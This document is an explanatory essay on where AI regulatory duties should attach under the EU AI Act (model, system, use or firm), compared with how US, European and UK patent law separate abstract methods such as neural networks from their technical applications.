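# Where AI rules should attach: the general-purpose model or the application built on it

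## What can a legal duty be attached to?

A general-purpose AI model is software that is trained on very large amounts of data, can do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into other firms' products. OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini language models are examples. One company trains such a model, and thousands of others use it for tutoring, medical notes, customer service or recruitment. A legislator who wants to prevent harm from those uses has to decide which duties to place on the company that made the model, the company that built a product around it, and the organisation that bought and uses the product.

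The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). The original 2021 proposal from the European Commission (the EU's executive) concentrated on end uses, and the Council and the Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. Patent law has involved a comparable difficulty for over fifty years. Patent offices refuse to protect an abstract method but will protect a technical application of it, so examiners and judges have had to decide where one ends and the other begins.

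### From the developer to the job applicant

Suppose a firm sells CV-screening software to employers but trains no model of its own. Its software uses an application programming interface (API, a channel through which one program calls another) to send each CV over the internet to a general-purpose model that a large AI company runs. The model returns a score and a short justification. The employer's recruiters see a ranked list of candidates and invite those near the top to interview.

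*Article 3* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, defines these parties by what they do. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. So the AI company is the provider of a general-purpose model, and the software firm is the provider of an AI system. Because the firm builds a model into its system, it is also a "downstream provider". The employer is a deployer. The applicant, who has no part in making or running the model or the system, is an "affected person".

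Real chains are often longer. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) adds the fine-tuner, a company that trains an existing model further, and notes that a large technology company may fill several roles at once. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) also counts intermediaries and suppliers of data and infrastructure. Four parties are still enough to show the difficulty, because each sees and controls something different.

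The model developer chooses the architecture, the training data and the built-in safety measures. It can foresee general faults, such as a language model's tendency to produce toxic text, but it is much less likely to know that a given request comes from a recruiter filling a warehouse job. If the developer hosts the model, the request passes through its servers, and *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) points out that whoever hosts a model receives usage data. Application developers and users often expect privacy from the host, though, so the developer may not be entitled to look at the data it holds. If the developer publishes the model for others to run, the new host receives the usage data instead.

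The software firm writes the scoring instructions, chooses the criteria and designs the screen that recruiters look at, but it cannot see inside the model. If the developer releases a new version, the rankings may change even if the firm changes nothing, and *AI Supply Chains* (2025) warns that a flaw in an update can spread to many downstream components. The firm also may not know all the instructions that its own product uses. Developers and builders steer language models with system prompts, which are standing instructions that accompany whatever the user types. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each organisation in the chain can add its own prompts but cannot see the others'.

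The employer decides which vacancies go through the tool, what data goes in, and whether anybody reads the CVs it ranks lowest. Teichmann places the duty of human oversight on the employer because the creator of a model cannot ensure that a person supervises its use in another organisation. The applicant controls a CV and may learn nothing beyond the outcome.

Typically, nobody can observe the whole system. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical workplace support chatbot. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a bought-in classifier flags a mental health crisis, and an open-weight model (one whose parameters anybody can download) writes a therapeutic reply. A passing complaint becomes a high-priority case with a formal report on file,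 which can happen without any component malfunctioning. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation at the end of a chain may not know about a risk: suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons; a supplier may not realise that it has created the risk; or the risk may come from the way the parts interact and appear only in use.

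Suppose the CV tool marks down people with gaps in their careers. The cause might be a pattern in the developer's training data, a line in the firm's instructions about steady progression, or the employer's own record of past hires, if the tool consults it. Each cause requires a different remedy from a different party, and a rejected applicant cannot tell which cause applies. The model's generality adds to the problem. If the law made the developer test for unfairness in hiring, it would, to be consistent, have to require similar tests for lending, schooling and every other sensitive use, most of which the developer has never seen. If the law left the testing to the firms that build applications, hundreds of them would each examine the same model from outside, and none of them could fix it.

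### Where the model stops and the system begins

A law that sets separate duties for models and systems must distinguish the two. Under Article 3, an AI system is, in short, a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. A general-purpose AI model is an AI model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into a variety of downstream systems. This second definition relies on the term "AI model", which the article doesn't define. The 2026 amendments didn't add a definition, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows. The nearest thing to guidance is in the preamble. Under *Recital 97*, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, models are essential components of systems but need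 additions, such as a user interface, to become systems.

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) set out to fill the gap. They screened 896 academic papers and kept 37. They also searched official, standards and policy documents by hand and found more than 80 definitions, though their abstract gives that figure as the number of documents. Across both searches, they counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model". Their material is mostly European and in English, apart from some Chinese documents.

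Most of the official definitions led back to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose 2019 AI principles became a common reference for regulators. In 2019 the OECD treated a model as a representation of the system's environment and used a separate term, "operational logic", for whatever turned inputs into outputs. For a self-driving car, the model would be roughly the car's picture of the road, and the operational logic would turn that picture into steering. In 2022 the OECD combined both ideas under the term "AI model". Its new diagram put the model where the operational logic had been, but the accompanying text still described the model as a representation. By 2024 Sun and colleagues had found five different descriptions in a single OECD memorandum, including a core component of a system, a representation, and any function from inputs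 to outputs, which comes close to describing the whole system.

The OECD concedes in that memorandum that "different interpretations of the word 'model' exist". This did little harm in a non-binding text that expressly left liability aside, but it became a problem when EU legislators adopted closely matching language in a statute that imposes obligations. The borrowing went both ways, since the OECD revised its definition with the EU's negotiations in view. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) still refer readers to the OECD memorandum for the phases of a system's life.

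Sun and colleagues derive their test from the OECD's 2024 wording. They first extract three criteria: the element is a core component that the system needs for inference (producing outputs from inputs), its parameters change during training, and they usually stay fixed afterwards. They then reduce these to two, so that an element belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They also include the architecture, because parameters alone cannot compute anything. Architecture here means only the exact sequence of operations that applies the parameters to an input. An AI system is one or more such models together with an interface to the outside, configuration and other components. The table applies the test to the CV-screening tool.

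| Element | What it might be in the CV-screening tool | Trained parameters? | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that resulted from the developer's training | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | A standing instruction to score each CV against the job description | No | No |
| Retrieval database | Job descriptions and company policies that the tool looks up as it works | No | No |
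| Output filter | A check that removes remarks about age or health | Only if someone trained it | Unclear |
| Add-on adapter | A small set of extra parameters, trained on recruiters' past ratings and attached to the unchanged base model | Yes | Yes |

Sun and colleagues count a trained filter as part of the model "in some cases" when they apply their criteria, but class filters as system components when they discuss regulation. Their rule for combining parts suggests a way to resolve this inconsistency. Under that rule, several trained parts form one model when they produce a single inference together and cannot produce it separately. An adapter is useless without its base model, so the two count as one model. A trained filter can usually do its job alone, which would make it a second model inside the same system.

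The adapter matters more for the allocation of duties. A firm that wants its tool to favour candidates with a forklift licence can add a sentence to the system prompt or train an adapter on examples. Recruiters might notice no difference, but on this test only the adapter changes the model, and a firm that changes a model may take on some of a model provider's duties. Sun and colleagues claim only to identify what thing has been changed, and leave open the later question of how large a change must be to trigger those duties.

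Companies' use of the word "model" does not match the test. They often sell trained parameters together with safety filters and system prompts and call the whole package a "model". OpenAI issued a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and switched to "System Card" with GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro, though the document covers product-level safety filtering. Regulators encourage the bundling itself, since the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists input and output filters among the appropriate safety measures for developers of the most capable models.

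The CV-screening firm therefore probably never deals with a model on its own. Its calls go through whatever the developer has wrapped around the weights, and the API itself is the kind of interface that, on Sun and colleagues' definition, helps turn a model into a system. Yet Recital 97 lists APIs among the ways of putting a *model* on the market. Sun and colleagues answer that a company whose product clearly contains a model keeps the duties of a model provider, whatever else the product includes. They also want providers to state in their documentation where the model ends. That would help downstream firms, but the provider, which has the most to gain from where the boundary falls, would be the first to draw it.

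A clear boundary also does not identify the cause of a harm. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison of AI supply chains to a blended soup, in which a bad taste may come from the combination rather than any single ingredient. They add that the same content-moderation service can be a finished application to one party and a component to another. Sun and colleagues would not object much to this, because they regard the boundary as a way to ensure that some identifiable party bears each duty. They would revise or drop it if it stopped matching real differences in control.

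### Model, system, use or firm

A duty attached to the model applies to the trained parameters wherever they are used. Under Recital 97, the Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider puts the model on the market, and they continue when the provider builds the model into its own system and sells that system. The AI company in the example would have these duties even if nobody ever used its model to screen a CV. Legislators then need a way to identify the models that matter, and one candidate is the amount of computation used in training.

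If the duty attaches to the system, the examination covers the assembled product that recruiters use, including its prompt, database, filter and interface. The software firm is responsible, and its weak point is the underlying model, which it cannot inspect.

The law can treat technically almost identical products differently depending on their use. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists a tool that scores and ranks CVs for recruiters as high-risk, the Act's category for systems in listed sensitive areas. A tool that helps a candidate tailor a CV to a vacancy is not high-risk, though both tools may use the same model to compare the same CV with the same advertisement. Software that only organises incoming CVs into a searchable database falls within the recruitment area but is not high-risk, because the Act makes an exception for narrow procedural tasks. The duties for high-risk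 systems of this kind will apply from 2 December 2027.

"Use" here means intended purpose, as the provider describes it in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. This gives the provider's own words considerable weight, an advantage that the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) aim to limit. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, officials would treat those uses as intended. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising promotes it. Under this reading, a general office assistant could count as a high-risk system even if it had no features made for recruiters. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

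The last option is to attach the duty to the firm, so that coverage depends on features of the company, such as its size or spending, rather than on what it sells. The Act makes little use of this. A provider can be a company of any size, and the definitions of small and mid-sized companies that legislators added in 2026 adjust how firms are treated within a scheme still based on models, systems and uses. A rule about firms could, however, cover models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, which the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes.

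## How does patent law separate an abstract method from its technical application?

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for twenty years from filing. An application usually contains several claims, each a sentence that states exactly what the owner can stop. Examiners apply separate tests to each claim. The claimed thing must be eligible, meaning that it is of a kind that patents can cover. It must also be novel, meaning that nobody has disclosed it before, and involve an inventive step (in the United States, non-obviousness), meaning that a skilled person would not have found it obvious. A brilliant new theorem fails the eligibility test, while a toaster with an ordinary timer is eligible but neither new nor inventive.

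Patent law has trouble classifying mathematical methods because one method can have many uses. A formula for how a quantity changes over time might control a furnace, price a bond or schedule a football match. A firm that owned the formula would have rights over part of each of those uses, including uses nobody had thought of yet. But if nobody could patent anything that relied on a formula, little of modern engineering could be patented. So American and European judges both look for an application of the method, but they test for one in different ways and at different stages.

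### From Benson to Alice

The US patent statute covers processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter, and it has no exception for mathematics. Judges created the exceptions for abstract ideas, laws of nature and natural phenomena. The US Supreme Court then applied these exceptions to computing in three decisions.

The applicants in *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972) claimed a method of converting numbers from one binary notation into another. The method would run on any general-purpose computer, and the Court noted that its uses could range from operating a train to checking driving licences. The Court refused the patent because it would in practice have been a patent on the mathematical procedure.

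In *Parker v. Flook* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to allow a patent on a method even though the applicant had limited it to one industry. The method used a formula to update an "alarm limit", the reading at which operators of a chemical process should suspect a problem. The applicant claimed it only for the catalytic conversion of hydrocarbons, so others could still have used the formula elsewhere. The Court treated the formula as if it were already known and found that the rest of the claim covered only monitoring and adjusting that chemical engineers already did.

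In *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), the Court reached the opposite result from *Flook* and found the claim eligible for a patent by five votes to four. The applicants cured synthetic rubber in a heated mould and used a well-known equation to work out when it was ready. They added continuous measurement of the temperature inside the mould, a computer that kept recalculating the time, and a press that opened at the right moment. The majority judged the claim as a whole and saw an industrial process that happened to use an equation. The process produced properly cured rubber, whereas Flook's method had ended with a new number. The two rulings are hard to reconcile, because the Court set the formula aside in *Flook* before it looked for an invention but declined to take the claim apart in *Diehr*.

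The present test dates from *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), about a computerised scheme in which a third party makes sure that both sides of a financial trade can pay. The Court applied two steps from *Mayo*, a medical case it had decided two years earlier. *Reflections on Recentive v. Fox*, by the law professor and patent attorney Ryan Abbott, explains that a judge first decides whether the claim is "directed to" an abstract idea, a law of nature or a natural phenomenon. If not, the claim is eligible. If so, the judge looks for additional elements that amount to "significantly more", which the Court also calls an "inventive concept". The scheme in *Alice* failed the first step because it was an old financial practice, which the Court treated as an abstract idea, and failed the second because it added only an ordinary computer to carry out that practice.

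The outcome then depends largely on how a judge describes the claim at the first step, since almost any software sounds abstract if described briefly enough. The Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, has mainly asked whether the software improves a technology. In *Enfish* (2016) it upheld claims to a new kind of database table because the table made the computer itself work better. In *McRO*, the same year, it upheld a method of matching animated lips to speech. Abbott contrasts these with claims that take an existing activity and add an instruction to do it on a computer or over the internet, which the court has long refused.

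### Using a network and improving one

*Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (April 2025) updated that instruction for machine learning. Recentive held four patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and create "network maps", which determine what a broadcaster's channels show in each regional market at a given time. People had done both jobs by hand. According to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims*, the Federal Circuit found that the claims disclosed nothing about machine learning except its use in a new environment. Recentive argued that its schedules updated themselves with real-time data, but it conceded that it did not claim any specific way of improving the algorithm. Doing a human task faster did not make the claims eligible either. At the second step, the court found that Recentive's supposed inventive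 concept, dynamic schedules made by machine learning, was just the abstract idea itself.

The court kept its holding narrow. It ruled out patents that "do no more than" apply generic machine learning to new data without disclosing an improvement to the models, but added that machine learning may well lead to patent-eligible inventions. Two trial judges in Delaware soon upheld AI claims, one covering a way to assess a property's condition from aerial photographs and the other a way to detect overlays in images. Abbott reports that both judges pointed to a specific technical problem and a specific arrangement for solving it. An application of machine learning can therefore be patented in the US, but the applicant has to explain how the machine learning performs the task.

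Recentive asked the Federal Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision mixed eligibility with novelty and obviousness. The complaint has some force, because a judge who dismisses a technique as "generic" or "well-known" is comparing the claim with what came before, and other sections of the statute already provide for that comparison. The Federal Circuit refused in July 2025, and the US Supreme Court declined to take the case that December.

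*Ex parte Desjardins* concerned a better way of training a model. A neural network that learns a second task often loses its skill at the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The applicants adjusted the network's parameters so it learned the new task while protecting its performance on the old one. A panel of the patent office's appeal board had rejected the claims as ineligible, and in September 2025 a more senior review panel overturned that rejection. The office made the ruling precedential on 4 November.

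*Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (2025), a memo to examiners from the office's deputy commissioner for patents, Charles Kim, sets out the reasoning. The review panel agreed that the claims recited mathematics, which is an abstract idea. Under the office's version of the *Alice* steps, examiners then ask whether the claim as a whole integrates the idea into a practical application. The panel found that it did, because the patent application described how the model itself would work better, using less storage and a less complex system while keeping its earlier skills, and because the claim included the parameter adjustment that produced those benefits. An applicant relying on such an improvement must explain it in the description, not merely assert it, and must include the steps that achieve it in the claim.

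Kim presents this as existing law, drawn from *Enfish* and *McRO*. The two 2025 decisions are consistent in principle, because Recentive disclosed no improvement to a model and Desjardins did. But *Desjardins* governs examiners and the appeal board, while a court that hears a challenge to a granted patent follows the Federal Circuit and the US Supreme Court. An owner could therefore obtain a patent under *Desjardins* and still lose it in litigation.

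### The words "as such"

European patent law rests on the European Patent Convention, a treaty that is separate from the EU and still includes the United Kingdom. Article 52 lists things that are not inventions, including mathematical methods, business schemes and computer programs, but it excludes them only "as such". The meaning of that phrase has been disputed for decades.

The appeal boards of the European Patent Office (EPO) now interpret the exclusions from patentability in applicants' favour. An invention must have technical character, and a claim has it if it involves any physical hardware, however ordinary. Lawyers call this the "any hardware" approach. A mathematical method is excluded on its own but counts as an invention when the claim specifies that a computer carries it out. Alone, this test would make the exclusion worthless, since applicants could avoid it by adding a computer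 to the claim.

The EPO mostly separates an abstract method from its technical application at a later stage, when it assesses inventive step under a rule from its 2002 *Comvik* decision. The company Comvik had claimed a mobile phone card with two identities, so that a user could split the bill between work and private calls. The board accepted that the card was technical, but it treated splitting the bill as a commercial aim that a business manager might give to an engineer. It then asked whether an engineer given that aim would have found the technical solution obvious. Under this rule, only features that contribute to the invention's technical character count towards inventive step, so a clever business idea cannot supply it, even if the idea takes up most of the claim.

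In 2021 the EPO's highest board, the Enlarged Board of Appeal, confirmed the approach in *G 1/19*, a case about simulating how pedestrians move through a building. The board described three steps where there had seemed to be two hurdles. Examiners check that there is an invention, filter out the features that don't help solve a technical problem, and then ask whether what remains is new and inventive.

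British courts had used a different test. In *Aerotel* (2006), the Court of Appeal told judges to interpret the claim, identify what it contributed to existing knowledge, ask whether that contribution fell solely within the list of excluded subject matter, and check that it was technical. Using a computer made no difference by itself, because the computer was seldom part of what the applicant had added. The EPO rejected *Aerotel* within weeks, in *Duns*, and for nearly twenty years British courts and the EPO applied different tests under the same treaty.

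### Emotional Perception

The case that ended the split began in April 2019, when a company called Emotional Perception AI applied to patent a system for recommending music and other media files. One neural network processes written descriptions of how listeners perceive tracks. The company trains a second network on measurable properties of the recordings, such as tone, timbre, speed and loudness, until the distances it calculates between tracks match the distances between their descriptions. The finished system can then use a track's sound alone to find another that should feel similar, whatever its genre, and send it to the user.

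A hearing officer at the UK Intellectual Property Office (UKIPO) refused the patent application in June 2022. According to the patent attorneys Keltie, the officer considered the network and its training abstract mathematics, but found that their use in a recommender took the claim outside the exclusion for mathematical methods. The claim still fell within the exclusion for computer programs. The High Court reversed the refusal in 2023, and the Court of Appeal restored the refusal in 2024, reasoning that the value of a recommendation was a matter of taste.

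In *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents*, the UK Supreme Court unanimously abandoned the *Aerotel* test on 11 February 2026. The court accepted the EPO's criticism that the test confused two questions. *Aerotel* compared a claim with earlier work to decide whether it was an invention, but that comparison belongs only in assessing novelty and inventive step. Recentive had unsuccessfully made almost the same complaint about American law.

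The justices also rejected the company's argument that a neural network is not a computer program because nobody writes it line by line. They defined a computer as a machine that performs computations, whether digital, analogue or quantum, and a program as any set of instructions that such a machine can follow to manipulate data. They excluded ovens, smoke detectors and old jukeboxes, which nobody uses to compute. According to the summary of the judgment in the UKIPO's *Search and Examination of UK Patent Applications under the Patents Act 1977* (2026), the instructions in a neural network are the weights and biases, the layout of the layers and the mathematical function that each artificial neuron applies. This is close to Sun and colleagues' definition of an AI model. The justices considered a neural network a program even though training produces the weights, and even if a manufacturer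 fixes them permanently in a chip.

A neural network is a program for a computer, but the claim passed because it also involved a database, a communications network and a user's device, and one piece of hardware is enough. The justices called this a very low hurdle and left the harder test to the "intermediate step", taken from *G 1/19*. At that step, an examiner asks whether each feature of the claim contributes to the technical character of the invention as a whole, regardless of whether the feature would look technical on its own. A formula may count because it helps to control a machine, while a processor may be disregarded because it only runs the invention.

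The justices kept British practice on inventive step. UK examiners may still use the *Pozzoli* method, which identifies the inventive concept and asks whether the differences from earlier work were obvious. The EPO instead defines a technical problem and asks whether the solution was obvious. Greg Corcoran, in *UK Assessment of Computer Implemented Inventions moves closer to EPO Practice*, notes that the justices adopted six of the seven principles in *Duns* and left out the one that would have required the EPO's method. The justices also declined to apply the intermediate step, since no party had argued it, and sent the case back to the hearing officer.

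The company did no better there. An examination report of 27 March 2026 found nothing in the application that could be used in an amendment to overcome the objections, according to the attorneys D Young & Co. A second report followed on 28 May. GJE's *Emotional Perception* shows what remained of the claim after the examiner had filtered it: a processor able to host and train neural networks, a memory for a database, a communications network, and a user device that could play files. The examiner had removed the network's special training and the improved recommendations, reasoning that running a network on a computer has no technical effect beyond the computer's normal workings and that matching sounds to human perceptions is not technical. Earlier documents already disclosed everything that was left.

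At the hearing in August, the company argued that the examiner had discounted too much of the invention. Marks & Clerk's *Emotional Perception and the limits of technical character at the UKIPO* reports that the company located its technical contribution in the training objective, which brings distances based on measurable signals into line with distances based on meaning. The office tested this argument with the example of banking software that would replace a loan officer, using a similar network trained on court judgments and past credit applications instead of sound. If the training objective is technical because of how the network learns, it's difficult to see why it should stop being technical when the data comes from a bank. But if it is technical only because the data comes from physical signals, the network has contributed less than the company suggested.

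The UKIPO hearing officer refused Emotional Perception's application again, even though the company had won on eligibility in the UK's highest court. World IP Review's *UKIPO’s veto of Emotional Perception patent is ‘not good for the economy’* reported on 2 October that he considered his reasoning in line with the judgment, while the company's counsel accused the office of "archaic thinking".

How much the new test changes in general is debatable. A reader's comment on Corcoran's article collects statements by British judges that *Aerotel* and the EPO's approach usually produced the same result, and suggests a rare exception. In a 2007 case about a gaming system, the judge accepted that the design needed fewer processing steps and transmissions, but disregarded these advantages because they came from implementing a business method. Under the new test, they might not be filtered out. Lewis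 Silkin's *Charting a new course* (2026) covers a similar early decision under the new test, about a gauge display with a programmed delay that stops it flickering when a reading hovers near the edge of the range. The examiner had objected that this was a program and a presentation of information. The hearing officer applied the intermediate step and disagreed with the examiner.

### Core AI and applied AI

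Before the judgment, the UKIPO's *Guidelines for examining patent applications relating to artificial intelligence (AI)* distinguished between "applied AI" and "core AI" inventions. An applied AI invention uses AI techniques in a field other than AI, or makes a computer work better. A core AI invention is an advance in AI itself, such as an improved model, algorithm or mathematical method. Both kinds had to make a technical contribution to be patentable, but applied AI had an obvious way of doing so and core AI seldom did.

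Patent applications for applied AI succeeded when the task was technical. The patent office's examples include reading number plates, finding faults in a gas supply and controlling a fuel injector. Applications failed when the task was commercial, administrative or purely textual, such as trading in financial instruments, forecasting sales or suggesting replies to a message. Some medical tasks counted as technical and others did not. Measuring the percentage of blood that leaves a heart qualified, but analysing patient health records did not, and the office treated selecting people for a medical trial as a business method. Some of these distinctions are thin. A court had accepted a system that raised an alarm when it found unsuitable language in children's electronic messages, because the alarm was technically better, yet the guidelines treat a trained junk-mail filter as a mere program.

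The office relied partly on EPO decisions for core AI. In *Mitsubishi* (T 0702/20), the applicant removed connections from a neural network according to a fixed pattern, which reduced the storage and computation it needed. The board accepted the saving but found that it arose only because the network was smaller and no longer did the same thing. In *Google* (T 1425/21), the applicant used a large network as the reference for training a smaller one, and the board rejected the claim for essentially the same reason. Core AI claims were more successful when the advance concerned the machine, for example a special-purpose processor for machine-learning computations or a way of dividing a network's work among different kinds of chip.

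In the UK, the boundary moved with each judgment in the Emotional Perception case. The update log in the UKIPO's *Examining patent applications relating to artificial intelligence (AI) inventions* (2022) shows that the office twice changed its conclusions on the same three worked examples of core AI, which were about optimising a network, avoiding unnecessary processing and choosing training data actively. After the High Court ruled for Emotional Perception, the office changed the examples to say that such inventions were not excluded from patentability. It changed them back in January 2025, after the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling.

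The January 2025 version of the AI guidelines instructs examiners to apply *Aerotel*, so the Supreme Court's ruling removed its legal basis. The UKIPO's practice notice of 14 July 2026 tells examiners to stop using *Aerotel* and to disregard a long stretch of the general examination manual, but it doesn't mention the AI guidelines or the words "core" and "applied". It refers examiners to the EPO's guidelines but doesn't require them to follow those guidelines. The distinction between core and applied AI no longer decides eligibility in the UK, since either kind of claim passes once it includes a computer. The distinction may well matter again at the filtering step, where examiners still have to decide which tasks are technical. Marks & Clerk's *Rewriting the rules* lists that as one of two questions the notice leaves open. The other is whether to filter the claim before or after comparing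 it with earlier work. In Emotional Perception's case, the examiner did it both ways and reached the same conclusion, according to CMS's *UK patent practice note about search and examination*.

### One network, four claims

Suppose a company develops a neural network and drafts four patent claims. The first covers the network itself, the second a method of training it to learn a new task without losing its ability to do an old one, the third its use to schedule concerts, and the fourth its use to adjust an insulin pump. The results below are inferences from the decisions already described, and the result for a real application would depend on its wording.

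A claim to the network itself, listing only layers, weights and operations, fails in both the United States and Europe. In the United States it is mathematics. In Europe it is not an invention because it includes no hardware, though a single piece would be enough, and this is the one situation in which UK examiners may still object on eligibility. If the claim adds "on a computer", an American examiner would regard the generic computer as adding nothing, as in *Alice*. A European examiner would accept that the claim is now an invention, but would then filter out the network and reject what is left as an ordinary computer. To overcome these objections in the United States, the company could describe and claim a specific improvement in how the network operates. In Europe it could adapt the network to particular hardware, a kind of technical implementation that the EPO's guidelines recognise,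 as CMS points out.

A US examiner should find a better training method like the one in *Desjardins* eligible. In Europe, it would pass the hardware test but probably fail at inventive step if the claim left the tasks unspecified. The American panel gave credit for reduced storage and complexity, while the European boards in *Mitsubishi* and *Google* gave none for similar savings. The comparison isn't exact, because the European boards objected that the smaller networks no longer did the same job, and the *Desjardins* method is meant to keep old abilities. Still, in *Bosch* (T 1952/21), the board refused a claim to a new design for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that neither adapted the workings of the computer nor put the system to a technical use. A European applicant would do better to name a technical task. The UKIPO compared training to calibrating a thermometer,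 which can be patentable because the thermometer has a technical purpose.

The American and European systems reach the same result on the concert scheduler. Under *Recentive*, the claim fails on eligibility in the United States unless the company discloses an improvement to the machine learning. In Europe the claim is eligible, but arranging concerts is a commercial aim. The examiner would treat that aim as *Comvik*'s board treated the divided phone bill, and would ask only whether the computing was inventive. The UK office had already refused a similar claim under *Aerotel*, for a deep-learning model that assigned customers' requests to service-centre staff.

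The insulin pump is the easiest case for European examiners. The EPO decided in *Koch & Sterzel* (T 0026/86) that a program controlling an X-ray machine was patentable, and in 2018 it added to its guidelines the example of a neural network that identifies irregular heartbeats in a heart monitor. The network's features could support an inventive step because they help to control the pump. In the United States, the company would rely on *Diehr*, arguing that its network controls a pump much as the program in that case controlled a rubber press. After *Recentive*, claiming only that machine learning sets the dose would be unwise. A claim that specified the sensor readings, how the network processed them and how the pump responded would be much safer.

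Small changes can bring the fourth claim closer to the boundary between abstract and technical. If the network only showed glucose information to the patient, an examiner would have to decide whether the display had a technical function or merely presented information. The Unified Patent Court, which hears patent disputes for a group of EU countries, recently considered such a claim. According to CMS, its appeal judges first compared the diabetes display with earlier work, then asked whether each difference contributed to the claim's technical character.

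An applicant for a medical patent must also explain how to build the invention. An EPO board rejected an application that used a neural network to estimate blood pressure in the aorta because it did not disclose which data would be suitable for training. Mondaq's *2026 EPO Guidelines* describes an expanded passage that requires applicants to disclose mathematical methods and training data in enough detail for a skilled reader to reproduce the result.

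| Claim | United States | EPO, and the UK since 2026 | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network alone, no hardware | Ineligible as mathematics | Ineligible as a mathematical method or program | Yes |
| The network on an ordinary computer | Ineligible unless it includes a specific improvement to the technology | Eligible, but probably no inventive step | Usually on the result, not on the reason |
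| A better general training method | Eligible at the patent office if the claim reflects a described improvement | Eligible, but probably no inventive step without a technical purpose or adaptation to hardware | No |
| Scheduling concerts with generic machine learning | Ineligible | Eligible, but the commercial aim cannot support an inventive step | On the result, not on the reason |
| Controlling an insulin pump | Probably eligible if the claim explains how | Eligible, and the network counts towards inventive step | Mostly |

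The second and fourth claims show how the American and European systems differ. An American applicant gains most from showing that the model has improved, whatever its use, while a European applicant gains most from tying the model to a technical use. In Europe, the model need not be much better than others, but the combination of model and use must still be inventive.

The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, a bill in the US Senate, would change which inventions are eligible for American patents. It would replace the judge-made exceptions with a short statutory list of exclusions, including processes that are mainly economic or commercial. But the exclusions would not apply to an invention that nobody could practically carry out without a machine. Abbott, who represents clients on both sides of the question, argues that this would make claims like Recentive's eligible and give established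 companies more power over start-ups. Supporters of reform reply that current law makes AI patents too hard to get, which he disputes. The proposal resembles Europe's "any hardware" rule, under which a concert scheduler is eligible because it uses a computer. But European examiners then disregard the commercial idea when judging inventive step. American examiners judge obviousness on the whole claim, so a new way of arranging concerts could still count in the applicant's favour.

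## What can regulators learn from patent law, and where does the comparison fail?

Judges refuse patents on abstract methods to keep the raw materials of invention free, while legislators regulate AI to prevent harm, but both have to separate a general technique from its particular uses. *Perverse Innovation* (Burk, 2015) compares firms that dodge regulation with companies that design around a competitor's patent, and *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) cites Burk's work in discussing AI rules. Burk's comparison is about granted patents, not the rule against patenting abstract methods, so the parallels below between that rule and AI duties are inferences from the patent cases.

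### Why judges leave building blocks free

In *Benson*, the US Supreme Court called abstract concepts "the basic tools of scientific and technological work". In *Mayo*, it added that a monopoly over such tools might hold back more innovation than it encouraged, a concern lawyers call pre-emption. But according to *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), a commentary from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the justices also accepted that every invention rests at some level on an abstract idea or a law of nature, and they did not want the bar on patenting these to "swallow all of patent law".

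Shahshahani (2025), in *Against the Abstract-Ideas Exclusion*, accepts that abstract ideas tend to have more later uses than applied ones, but he denies that this is a reason to refuse patents on them. An idea with a thousand uses does more harm if one company owns it, but it is also more valuable to society, so rewarding the person who finds it is more important. As ideas become more abstract, the benefits of allowing patents might therefore rise as fast as the harms, or faster. The exclusion makes sense only if there is a level of abstractness below which the benefits exceed the harms and above which the harms exceed the benefits. Shahshahani calls this the single-crossing condition, because the benefit and harm curves cross once, and he finds that no court has given a reason to believe it.

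Defenders of the exclusion often reply that scientists do basic research out of curiosity or for prestige, so patents would add little. Shahshahani considers this circular, since people who want to make money may avoid basic research because they can't patent the results. He does not conclude that the US should simply start granting such patents. Public research funding has developed on the assumption that basic science is unpatentable, so changing only the patent rule could make matters worse. He shows that the courts have assumed an answer to an empirical question, but he does not prove that the curves fail to cross.

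In *Rogue AI Patents and the USPTO's Rejection of Alice*, Zuchniarz weighs the benefits and drawbacks of patents separately for different AI inventions. He would usually allow patents on AI methods and models, because patents are likely to encourage them and unlikely to discourage later inventors. He would refuse patents on datasets and on applications of AI. The building-block argument would support nearly the opposite policy, leaving the general layer free for all and allowing patents on applications.

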